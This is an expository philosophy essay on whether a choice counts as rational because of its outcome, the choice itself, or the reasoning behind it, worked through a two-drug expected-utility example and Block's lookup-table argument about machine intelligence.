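# Whether a choice is rational because of how it was reached, in people and in machines

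## What is being judged when a choice is called rational

Rationality, in its most common sense, is responsiveness to reasons. A rational person believes what the evidence supports and does what there is good reason to do. People apply the word "rational" to single beliefs and actions, to habits and rules, and to whole persons. Decision theory, the philosophy of action and artificial intelligence (AI) all study the rationality of choices, and AI engineers commonly try to build agents that are as rational as possible. These fields do not quite agree on what an agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of a widely used AI textbook, counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, even a clock, as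 a degenerate case.

Someone who calls a choice rational may be judging any of four things. The first is the outcome, or what happened afterwards, including the effects of luck. The second is the choice itself, compared with the alternatives given what the agent knew at the time. The third is the process, the mental or computational steps that produced this particular choice. The fourth is the procedure, a reusable method that often underlies the process and that the agent would use again on the next case.

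Ordinary language tends to blur a choice with the process that led to it. The philosopher Daniel Laurier, in *In Search of Objective Agent Rationality*, distinguishes whether an act is rational for someone from whether that person is being rational in doing it. Whether an act is rational for someone usually depends on how well it fits that person's beliefs and desires, and it can fit them even if the person never performs it. Whether the person is being rational depends on how the act came about, since people can have good reasons for what they do but not act for those reasons. Laurier traces the distinction to Roderick Firth, who drew it in 1978 for the justification of beliefs. Laurier considers the rationality of rules and dispositions mostly derivative. On his view, a rule is rational if applying it successfully leads an agent to do what is rational for that agent.

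### Expected utility and the two drugs

The usual measure of the choice itself is expected utility, which comes from decision theory. An option is something the agent can do. A belief here is a probability, the agent's degree of confidence that the world is a certain way. To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable, and a utility is a number that records the strength of such preferences. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result if the agent takes the option.

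Suppose a patient must choose between two drugs. Drug A works with probability 0.8 and always has side effects. Drug B works with probability 0.6 and has none. A cure is worth 100, staying ill is worth 0, and side effects subtract 10 whether or not the drug works. Taking A therefore leads to a result worth 90 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2.

EU(A) = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70

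EU(B) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

A is the better choice, and it remains so as long as side effects lower its score by less than 20. If they lower it by 30, A scores only 50 and the patient should take B.

The numbers measure strength of preference, not money or pleasure. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring it with gambles. On their method, a cost of 10 means that the patient would be indifferent between a guaranteed cure with side effects and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of a cure without them and a 0.1 chance of plain illness. At a cost of 30, a 0.7 chance of the cure without side effects would be enough for indifference. The zero point and the unit are conventions, so shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change any verdict. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions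 can be represented as maximising expected utility. Leonard Savage proved a similar result in which the agent's preferences also reveal the probabilities.

Strength of preference matters here, as well as order. The patient ranks the four possible results the same way at both prices (cure without side effects, cure with side effects, illness without side effects, illness with side effects), yet the better drug changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a parallel case about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With one set of utilities, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, taking it scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4.

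Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to given ends, but there are alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Only risk aversion could change the result for the two drugs, and it would have to be extreme.

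### Four ways of arriving at drug A

Four patients face this choice with the same leaflet, and for each of them the side effects count as a loss of 10. The calculating chooser calculates both totals and takes the drug with the higher one. The forgetful chooser has read about the side effects but leaves them out, gets 80 against 60, and takes A. The table user calculates nothing and looks up the case in a complete and correct table that someone else compiled. The alphabetical chooser takes the drug whose name comes first in the alphabet.

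All four patients choose option A, which is worth 70, over the alternative, which is worth 60, and each has a 0.8 chance of a cure. An assessor who looks only at the choice, given what the patients knew, has no reason to rank one patient above another. The differences between them begin to show when side effects count more heavily against an option.

| Chooser | How the choice comes about | Side effects cost 10 | Side effects cost 30 |
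|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Works out both expected utilities | A | B |
| Forgetful | Works them out without the side effects | A | A |
| Table user | Looks up the answer | A | B |
| Alphabetical | Takes the first name | A | A |

At the higher price, the forgetful chooser and the alphabetical chooser both take drug A, which is worth 50, when they could have had drug B, which is worth 60. We can tell them apart by testing a case where A works with a probability of only 0.5. The forgetful chooser then miscalculates A's value as 50, compares it with 60 for B, and switches to B, while the alphabetical chooser still takes A. Observing people's choices in enough well-chosen cases can therefore reveal a good deal about how they reach them.

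It also gives a way to score procedures. In a run of cases where side effects take off 10 points half the time and 30 the other half, the calculating chooser and the table user average 65 points, while the forgetful and alphabetical choosers average 60. If the larger deduction comes up only once in a hundred cases, the gap shrinks to a tenth of a point. How good a procedure is therefore depends on the cases it will be used on. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If the ball disappears on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Its routine works well where it evolved but fails when one of its built-in assumptions is false.

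No such test separates the calculating chooser from the table user. They take the same drug whatever the prices and probabilities, because the table lists the answers that the calculations would give. Russell and Norvig grant that a table-driven agent does what its designer wants, but explain why nobody should hope to build one for a complex task. A table for chess alone would need about 35^100 entries, a number of 155 digits, and the agent would have no suitable response if its environment changed unexpectedly. Any real table is finite, so a drug missing from it would reveal that the person was relying on a table, but the philosophical puzzle assumes a complete one.

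The credit for a good choice may also belong to whoever designed the thing that made it. Suppose a manufacturer foresaw that a clock's owner would travel to Australia and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would behave perfectly, but Russell and Norvig write that the intelligence "seems to belong to the clock's designer". Similarly, the intelligence behind the drug table could be thought to belong to whoever compiled it.

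The philosopher Ned Block defends the general claim behind this unease in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argues that two systems could behave identically, and would have done so even if their inputs had been different, yet process information so differently that one is intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, so extending his claim to the rationality of a single choice requires further argument. The claim about intelligence is also disputed. Block's example is a machine that answers questions as a person would, and a reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's failing to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

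### Bad luck and bad choices

Drug A fails to cure one patient in five. A patient who takes it when side effects count as a loss of 10, and stays ill, made a good choice and was unlucky. If the two drugs work independently, 12 in every 100 patients who take A will stay ill when B would have cured them, but even they made the better choice. When side effects count as a loss of 30, taking A is the wrong choice, yet four out of five patients who take it will recover.

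Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. His choice to cross was still rational. Someone with radar that detected falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational, because rationality depends on expected success given what the agent has perceived. They define an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given its perceptions and built-in knowledge.

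Under this standard, ignorance does not always excuse a choice. A man who steps into a busy road without looking chooses badly even if he saw no truck, because he could have looked first and that was the better option. The drug example shows how to calculate the value of looking. If a patient has not read the leaflet and thinks side effects are equally likely to lower A's utility by 10 or by 30, A has an expected utility of 60, the same as B. A patient who reads first will take A if the reduction is 10, for a utility of 70, and B if it is 30, for a utility of 60, which averages 65. Reading is therefore worth 5, and a patient who skips it when the effort would lower utility by less than 5 has chosen badly, however well the drug then works.

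Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, state without qualification that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. Their experiments showed that people find this principle hard to follow. But they also explain that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, as is often the case. Suppose a judge knows only that a patient took one of the two drugs, with even odds on each, and stayed ill. Failure is twice as likely on B as on A, so the judge should now put the odds at two to one that the patient took B, which was the worse choice at the lower weight for side effects. Once the judge learns which drug the patient took and what the leaflet said, the failure is no further evidence about the quality of the choice.

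Outcomes can also inform later choices. If A fails ten patients in a row, later patients have reason to doubt the figure of 0.8 and choose differently, though those ten still chose well on the figures they had.

Advice for practitioners now treats much of this as elementary. Amstat News (2026) crosses good and bad decisions with good and bad outcomes in a two-by-two table, where a good decision with a bad outcome is a "bad beat" and a bad decision with a good outcome is "dumb luck". The National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026) borrows the poker term "resulting" for judging a decision by how it turned out. But both treat the quality of the choice and the quality of the process as the same thing. That is a mistake, because the alphabetical chooser made a good choice through a bad process, and the two-by-two table has no cell for that. The National Academies also repeat the rule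 that the correct play is the one most likely to win. With side effects at 30, that rule picks drug A because it still cures more patients, even though B is still the better choice.

### What the dispute is about

Decision theorists seldom defend judging a choice's rationality by its outcome, but they and philosophers disagree about what to judge instead. On one view, only the choice matters, given the agent's beliefs and preferences, so all four patients chose equally rationally when side effects count as a loss of 10. Others hold that the reasoning matters, so a rational agent must act because of the considerations that favour an option and not merely in line with them. The economist Herbert Simon drew a related distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. Theorists of bounded optimality start from the fact that thinking takes time and computation, and ask whether the agent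 runs the program that does best, on average, on its machine and in its environment. Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, raises the question of whether a choice that could not have gone otherwise can be rational, which applies to all four patients. Where others can predict a choice by studying the chooser's design, some decision theorists argue that the agent should consider its whole decision procedure when choosing, because the prediction depends on that procedure as much as the act does.

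How a choice was reached can be examined more directly in a machine than in a person. With people, an observer mostly sees the choice and hears an account of the reasons for it. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes assessing outputs from assessing processes, and finds that AI research also concentrates on outputs, partly because behaviour is easier to observe. Yet an engineer can copy a program and run it again on the same case, changing only the penalty for side effects from 10 to 30, whereas nobody can return a patient to the moment before a choice with all memory of the first attempt gone. The engineer can also read the code, which for a short program shows whether it calculates its answers or looks them up in a table, something no test of behaviour could settle. The builders of a large neural network can likewise read every number inside it, but it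 is much harder for them to tell from those numbers how the network chooses.

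## The view that only the choice counts

On the view that only the choice counts, a choice is rational if no available option has a higher expected utility, given what the agent believes and wants at the time. How the agent reached the choice may help to predict later choices, but it does not affect whether this one is rational. If a program recommends drug A, for example, it makes no difference whether the program calculated its answer or looked it up in a table.

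The best argument for the view is that people don't need to know how a choice would be reached to work out which choice is right. When a patient asks a pharmacist which drug to take, the pharmacist has to know how likely each drug is to work and how much the patient minds side effects. She does not have to know whether the patient would otherwise have calculated the answer, consulted a table or chosen alphabetically. If the reasoning behind a choice helped determine whether it was right, she would have to ask about that too, and it is hard to see how she could use the answer.

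All four patients therefore chose rationally when side effects counted for 10, even the one who chose alphabetically. Supporters of the view can still criticise his habit, because it will lead him to the worse drug when side effects count for 30, but they deny that this criticism of him makes his choice of A any less rational. In Laurier's terms, taking A is rational for him even if he is not being rational in taking it.

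### Criteria and decision procedures

Moral philosophers met a similar problem with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone affected. Critics objected that nobody could work out all those consequences before acting. Eugene Bales replied in 1971 that utilitarians offer a criterion of right action, an account of what makes acts right, rather than a procedure for deciding what to do. The best decision procedure might involve very little thought about consequences.

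Peter Railton developed the point in 1984 with the example of Juan, who pays for an extra trip to see his unhappy wife when the money might have done more good as a donation. Railton allows that the trip may be the wrong act but that Juan may still have the character he ought to have, because a husband who weighed his marriage against charity every time might do less good over a lifetime. Railton judges acts by the results they would actually have, but decision theorists can draw the same distinction for expected results. For example, a doctor might prescribe A to everyone in a clinic where side effects subtract 30 from A's value for only one patient in a hundred. Her rule loses so little on average that she may be wise to keep it rather than check every patient, even though A is the worse choice for that one patient.

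The distinction between a criterion for rational choice and a procedure for choosing answers the complaint that nobody calculates expected utilities all day. It is a weaker answer to a complaint in *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post about a book on practical reasoning. The post describes a commuter who daydreams on the subway until he reaches his stop. At every moment he could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat, and if any of these had greater utility, he fell short of the ideal. Yet the trip seems perfectly rational, since he was riding to work and got there. The distinction excuses him for not comparing seats, but staying in the worse seat still counts as a mistake. A supporter of the view can accept this and add that the mistake is tiny.

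The post traces the problem to the assumption that people rank everything they might do. Someone who wants to read novels and also to do her job properly may have no settled preference between reading 3,182 novels while barely doing her job and reading 3,181 while doing it slightly better. The drug example avoids this difficulty because it specifies the patients' utilities.

### Judging the moment of choice

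Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality gives another reason to ignore past reasoning when judging a choice. Hedden holds that what it is rational for someone to believe or do at a given moment depends only on their mental states at that moment. Part of his case rests on puzzles about personal identity. If a person splits into two, it may be unclear whether the earlier thinker and the present chooser are the same person, but this does not seem to matter to what the chooser should do now. People also often cannot recall their past reasoning. A patient who has forgotten how she settled on drug A can still ask whether A is best given what she now believes and wants. Other philosophers, including Michael Bratman and David Gauthier, allow a person's earlier attitudes and actions to affect what is rational now.

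On Hedden's theory, whether it is rational for the forgetful chooser to take A depends on whether she still believes that it has side effects. If she does but leaves them out of the sum, taking A when they count 30 against it is a mistake by her own beliefs and preferences. Taking A is rational if she has lost the belief. If she did anything wrong in that case, it was earlier, when she failed to reread the leaflet.

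The theory by itself makes the history of a choice irrelevant, but not the whole process behind it. Whether a patient takes A because of its chance of a cure or because of the first letter of its name may be a fact about the moment of choosing. Someone who thinks that only the choice counts needs the pharmacist argument, or something like it, to show that this fact is irrelevant too.

### What a representation theorem proves

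Expected utilities depend on probabilities and utilities inside the agent's mind, which nobody can observe directly. Representation theorems promise a way round this by starting from preferences. The four consistency conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, known as axioms, apply to preferences among gambles with known probabilities:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
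- **Transitivity:** an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers any gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.

For any agent who satisfies all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

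Σ pᵢ u(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(oᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome oᵢ under X and Y.

Savage began with less. His agent ranks acts whose results depend on the state of the world, such as whether it rains, and starts with no probabilities at all. From a longer list of axioms Savage derived a utility function and a probability function P together, such that the agent ranks act f at least as high as act g exactly when

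Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s))

with the sums running over the possible states s. The probabilities come from bets. An agent who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if it does not counts as thinking rain more likely than not.

Neither theorem has a premise about how the agent forms preferences, so nothing about that process follows from either one. If the preferences of the agent who calculates satisfy the axioms, so do those of the agent who uses a lookup table, and the same utilities represent both. This is true whatever Block's lookup-table argument implies about the agents' intelligence.

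Milton Friedman defended this indifference to how choices are made in a 1953 essay on method in economics. An observer can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player knows the relevant formulas and works out the angles instantly. The player does no such thing, but the predictions succeed because a player whose shots were far from the calculated ones would not be an expert. Friedman thought economists could likewise assume that firms maximise profits, since firms that come nowhere near doing so tend to fail. His argument gives economists a reason to ignore how people decide as long as the forecasts are accurate, but it doesn't establish that the decisions are rational.

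The forecasts are often wrong, too. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. They also cite experiments in which people reliably violate the independence and transitivity axioms, and they judge that rival theories predict human choices better. These findings don't count against expected utility as a standard, since people can fall short of a standard, but they do mean that the theorems seldom apply exactly to real people.

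### The same bets with different beliefs

Even where the axioms hold, choices do not fix beliefs and desires. Take someone who is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it does not. The obvious explanation is that she thinks rain has probability 1/2 and values money equally in both cases. But she may think rain has probability 2/3 and value money half as much when it rains, perhaps because she stays at home and has nothing to spend it on. If £10 is worth 1 to her in dry weather, the two bets then have the same expected utility:

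£10 if it rains: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

£10 if it stays dry: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

We cannot tell the two explanations apart by offering her different sums. Let v(x) be the value of x pounds in dry weather, and consider any bet that pays x if it rains and y if it does not. The bet is worth ½v(x) + ½v(y) on the first explanation and ⅓v(x) + ⅓v(y) on the second. Because the second value is always two-thirds of the first, both explanations rank all such bets in the same order. An explanation with any other probability of rain between 0 and 1 would give the same ranking, provided that the value of money in the rain changes to compensate.

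Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which the agent receives it. Savage's method yields 1/2 only because he assumed that a prize has the same value in every state. The paper *Do bets reveal beliefs?* makes the stronger claim that any complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices.

On either explanation, she should be indifferent between the two bets, so a supporter of the view might reply that the ambiguity is harmless. But if the forecast gives a two-in-three chance of rain and she has no other evidence, her belief fits the evidence on only one explanation. An assessor who looks only at her bets cannot tell whether that explanation is the correct one.

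### What the theorems leave open

Meacham and Weisberg argue that, in general, an agent can be represented in a certain way without that representation describing its mind. A cash machine behaves like a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he keeps acting to protect her. Anyone who applied Savage's theorem to his preferences would still credit him with his old beliefs and desires, even though he is choosing badly given the ones he now has.

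The gap also weakens a popular argument for expected utility as a standard. According to this argument, our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences do so can be represented as maximising expected utility, so we ought to maximise it. Meacham and Weisberg reply with the example of Jones, who pours a glass of fine whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility by his own beliefs and desires. He still meets every demand in the argument's premises as long as his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility.

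Meacham and Weisberg object to closing the gap by assuming that the represented beliefs and desires are the real ones. They argue that this assumption is either a psychological claim without evidence or a new definition of "belief" and "desire". On the new definition, everyone who has beliefs and desires automatically maximises expected utility, so advice to do so is empty. Concluding only that people should act as if they maximised expected utility does not help either, because that amounts to telling them to satisfy the axioms, which was already a premise of the argument.

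Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that probabilities are not the only numbers that fit an agent's preferences. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, each probability p below 1 is replaced with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers break the laws of probability but keep the same order, and an agent who combined them with utilities by a suitably different rule would have the same preferences. Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such representations are real. On this view, an agent may really think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely the agent thinks it is.

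Meacham and Weisberg find this consequence unacceptable. People hardly hesitate when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they might hesitate when choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being an alien. The obvious explanation is that the first two beliefs differ greatly in strength, while the second two hardly differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that the beliefs and desires used to represent an agent's preferences need not be the agent's real ones, but suggest that the best explanation of those preferences will usually be that the agent does have those beliefs and desires. This is reasonable when no rival explanation exists, but weaker when the agent is known to choose by using a table or alphabetical order.

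Expected utility can also serve as a standard without the representation theorems. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives expected utility from the principle of dominance, roughly that an option is better if it does better however things turn out. Someone who holds that only the choice counts can also start with beliefs and desires as real states of the agent, but must then give up hope of finding them in choices alone.

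### Whether preferences are mental states

Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether there is anything to find beyond the choices themselves. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the two sides mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, as electrons are, even if nobody can observe them directly. Behaviourists treat them as ways of redescribing what people do. Behaviourism survives in economics mainly as revealed preference theory, whose core view is that preferences are just patterns in choices.

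Dietrich and List defend mentalism against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics" in 2008. On that view, only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and two theories with the same implications for choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that the evidence available to a science can grow, as it did when physicists detected the Higgs boson, and that economists could also draw on what people say or on brain data. They add that a theory is often about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, for example, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List's mentalism does not require economists to explain choices by brain processes, since they regard the mind as a higher level of description.

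Critics of revealed preference theory often object that it needs to refer to beliefs. A patient who swallows drug B thinking it is drug A has not revealed a preference for B, and nobody can say what she chose without knowing what she thought she was taking. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that theorists need some facts about the agent's mind to describe the options, but argues that they can still treat preferences among those options as behavioural. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. She argues that a good explanation can bring many choices under one pattern without naming their causes.

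Functionalists define a mental state by its role in linking inputs, other mental states and behaviour. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that when economists propose mental states of this kind, their hypotheses are really about which inputs lead to which outputs, and so are hard to tell from behaviourist ones. The matter is still disputed, and in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) argues against the revival of revealed preference theory.

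Most of this dispute is about how to explain choices, and judging them may be different. Samir Okasha, whose work Dietrich and List discuss, argues that a mentalist reading of decision theory suits explaining behaviour, while a behaviourist reading suits advising people how to choose.

The four patients raise a difficulty for the second half of Okasha's position. Suppose an observer sees only which drugs they take. The forgetful chooser takes A whether its side effects are mild or severe, and switches to B when A's chance of working falls to 0.5. Someone who did not mind side effects at all and always maximised expected utility would make the same choices. The alphabetical chooser always takes A, which always has side effects, so his choices fit someone who values side effects more than a cure. On a strictly behaviourist reading, neither has yet made a mistake.

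More observations might reveal a conflict between choices. If the alphabetical chooser also buys a pill that removes side effects, he can hardly want them. But the conflict alone does not show whether choosing the drug or buying the pill was the mistake, and an observer could always explain it away by crediting him with a strong preference for names early in the alphabet. Meacham and Weisberg warn against such explanations, because if a utility function includes every habit and impulse, no choice can count as a mistake.

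When side effects count as a loss of 30, an assessor who says he should have taken B needs to know that he really dislikes them that much. The view that only the choice counts therefore works as a standard only if it includes some facts about the agent's mind. Its supporters cannot then exclude the agent's reasoning merely because it is hidden, since desires are hidden too. They have to show that reasoning is irrelevant to the quality of a choice in a way that desires are not. Their best argument for that is still the pharmacist, who asks about desires but not about reasoning.

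## The view that the reasoning counts

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon argued that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". Economists call behaviour rational when it suits the agent's goal within the limits of the situation. Simon named this substantive rationality. Psychologists usually call behaviour rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, which he named procedural rationality.

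Herbert Simon's example was the problem of finding the cheapest diet with enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, only one diet is substantively rational, whether the shopper calculates it or copies a neighbour's shopping list. A psychologist wants to know how the shopper arrived at it, and would not call a sudden impulse to buy the right foods rational, however well it served the goal.

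Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, complained that economists had mostly studied the results of rational choice and neglected the process. He also noted that a custom can serve a society's needs without anyone intending it to, so behaviour can suit a goal without any deliberation behind it. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, argues that "procedural rationality" expresses Simon's view better than his more famous phrase "bounded rationality", which mainly denies that people can live up to the economists' ideal. Deliberation still has only a small part in standard decision theory. Huttegger notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) that the theory takes the agent's current beliefs and desires as given and treats any deliberation beyond the calculation itself as part of setting up the problem.

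Simon named two properties and could allow that a choice has one without the other. On the stronger view that the reasoning counts, people are rational in making a choice only if they reached it in the right way, however good the choice is.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers usually argue for this claim by comparing choices with beliefs. Suppose a juror hears overwhelming evidence that a defendant is guilty but ignores it, and believes he is guilty because she dislikes his face. The evidence supports her belief, but she is not justified in holding it because she does not base it on the evidence. Firth called the support she has "propositional" justification and the kind she lacks "doxastic" justification.

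The alphabetical chooser is in the same position. He has read that drug A works more often, which is a good reason to take it, but he takes it because of its name. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that the difference lies in what causes the act. People may have several reasons for doing something, and the ones they act for are the ones that lead them to do it. (Whether reasons can be physical causes is a separate question that bears on determinism.)

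The comparison with belief is imperfect. Laurier observes that people can form a belief irrationally and later be rational in keeping it. The juror could review the evidence and keep her belief because of it. An action can't acquire better grounds once it is done, but an intention can acquire them before it is carried out. If the alphabetical chooser picks A on Monday, studies the figures on Tuesday and sticks to A because of them, he has a good reason for taking A on Wednesday and acts on it.

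Causes can affect what someone has done as well as how well they did it. In Block's example, the same series of movements would be a throw if it had one mental cause, but a dance to get ants off if it had another.

Defenders of the reasoning view can accept that the pharmacist is right to recommend a drug without asking how the patient would have decided, because her job is to say which drug is better. But advising people is not the only purpose for which we assess their choices. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, whether patients are able to make a decision depends partly on whether they can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information. An unwise decision is not enough to show that they lack this ability. A doctor could therefore conclude that one patient is able to decide and another is not, even though both ask for drug A. The Act does not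 settle the philosophical dispute, because it concerns the ability to reason rather than the reasoning behind a particular choice.

### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself found a problem with explaining actions by their causes. In 1973 he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

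A patient might work out that drug A is better and be so excited by the result that he absent-mindedly picks up the nearest bottle, which happens to contain A. His calculation caused him to take A, but what it showed was not his reason for taking it. Philosophers call this deviant causation. A defender of the reasoning view must therefore say that reasons have to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

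Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that what matters is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening. A climber who was letting go on purpose could tighten his grip again if he changed his mind, but the unnerved climber has no such control. This account works well for the climber, but it is less useful for telling the calculating chooser from the table user. Both pick up the bottle deliberately, and both would have picked up the other one if the figures had been different enough. If only the calculating chooser is rational, the difference must be in how each settled on A before reaching for it.

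### Requirements on states and on processes

In 2005, Niko Kolodny distinguished state requirements of rationality from process requirements. Suppose a patient believes that she ought to take B but intends to take A. A state requirement forbids this combination of attitudes, and any way of ending it satisfies the requirement, including changing her intention, giving up her belief, or forgetting the matter after a knock on the head. A process requirement governs how she responds to the conflict. According to Kolodny, she is required to form the intention to take B on the basis of her belief. She cannot properly reason from "I am not going to take B" to "so it is not true that I ought to", which would be wishful thinking.

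A person can satisfy a state requirement by any means, even a knock on the head, but can satisfy a process requirement of this kind only by reasoning. Kolodny thought that the requirements governing conflicts between attitudes are process requirements. If he is right, knowing only what someone believed, wanted and chose is not enough to tell whether she did what rationality required. Hedden's time-slice theory rules out such requirements because they connect one moment with the next.

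In his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, John Broome holds that most requirements of rationality concern combinations of attitudes, but he also explains in detail what reasoning is. On his account, reasoning starts with attitudes the person already has, such as an intention to stay dry and a belief that this will take an umbrella. The person operates on the contents of those attitudes by following a rule, and so acquires a new attitude, the intention to take an umbrella. To follow a rule, and not just behave in line with it, the person must be disposed to proceed in that way and to have it seem right, while remaining open to correction.

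Broome's account explains why the climber did not reason his way to letting go, since his hands slipped. It does not by itself show that the alphabetical chooser reasoned badly, because he may well be following a rule that seems right to him. To criticise his reasoning, we also need to know which rules are correct. Broome holds that the correct rules correspond to what rationality permits people to base an attitude on.

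### A machine that looks up its replies

Block gives the most influential argument that behaviour is not enough. He argues against a claim inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The claim is that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

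1. Choose a length for the test, such as an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's reply it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.
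4. The machine therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type.
5. Yet it only searches a list, and in Block's words it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the replies come about.

Block rejects the objection that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. A machine that could learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. But if the list-searching machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who appears to be a genius when he plays two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other.

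The argument allows for intelligent beings that do not think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds work differently, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some processes are too simple to count as intelligent. He admits he cannot say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks, but suggests it may involve applying general principles of learning and problem solving.

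Applying Block's argument to rational choice requires another premise, that only something that thinks or reasons can choose rationally. Russell and Norvig would not need to accept that premise. They define rationality by expected performance alone, so a complete and correct lookup table could make a machine perfectly rational by their definition, even if Block is right that the machine is not intelligent.

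### Whether the table's size matters

Suppose a machine receives the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and has a stored response to every possible set of answers. The number of entries it needs is

2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30

A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years to complete the table. Each extra question doubles the number of entries, so a table for 200 questions would have more entries than the sun has atoms. By contrast, the rule "act if more than half the answers are yes" fits on one line and covers every case.

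Conversation is far worse. Block assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and a test of 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a judge could type about 10^367 different messages at each turn, even with strict limits on length and vocabulary. Fifty turns would give about 10^18,350 combinations. (McDermott's own total is 10^17,500, but at this scale the discrepancy hardly matters.)

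Block replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, because a definition has to cover every conceivable case, but it is less effective against someone who regards sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence. McDermott reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's argument that Turing never offered a definition and needed to claim only that any machine that does well in the test in the actual world thinks. Shieber (2006) proposes a similar compromise, in which the test can reveal the extra conditions that intelligence requires if we ask for statistical instead of logical proof and make weak assumptions about what anyone could build.

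Neither response refutes the view that the reasoning counts. If a long conversation is good evidence of intelligence because no real machine could get through it with a lookup table, then the conversation matters because of what it shows about the process. Block makes the same point about a proposal to amend the definition to require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without its search growing out of control, since anyone who accepts that amendment has agreed that the process matters.

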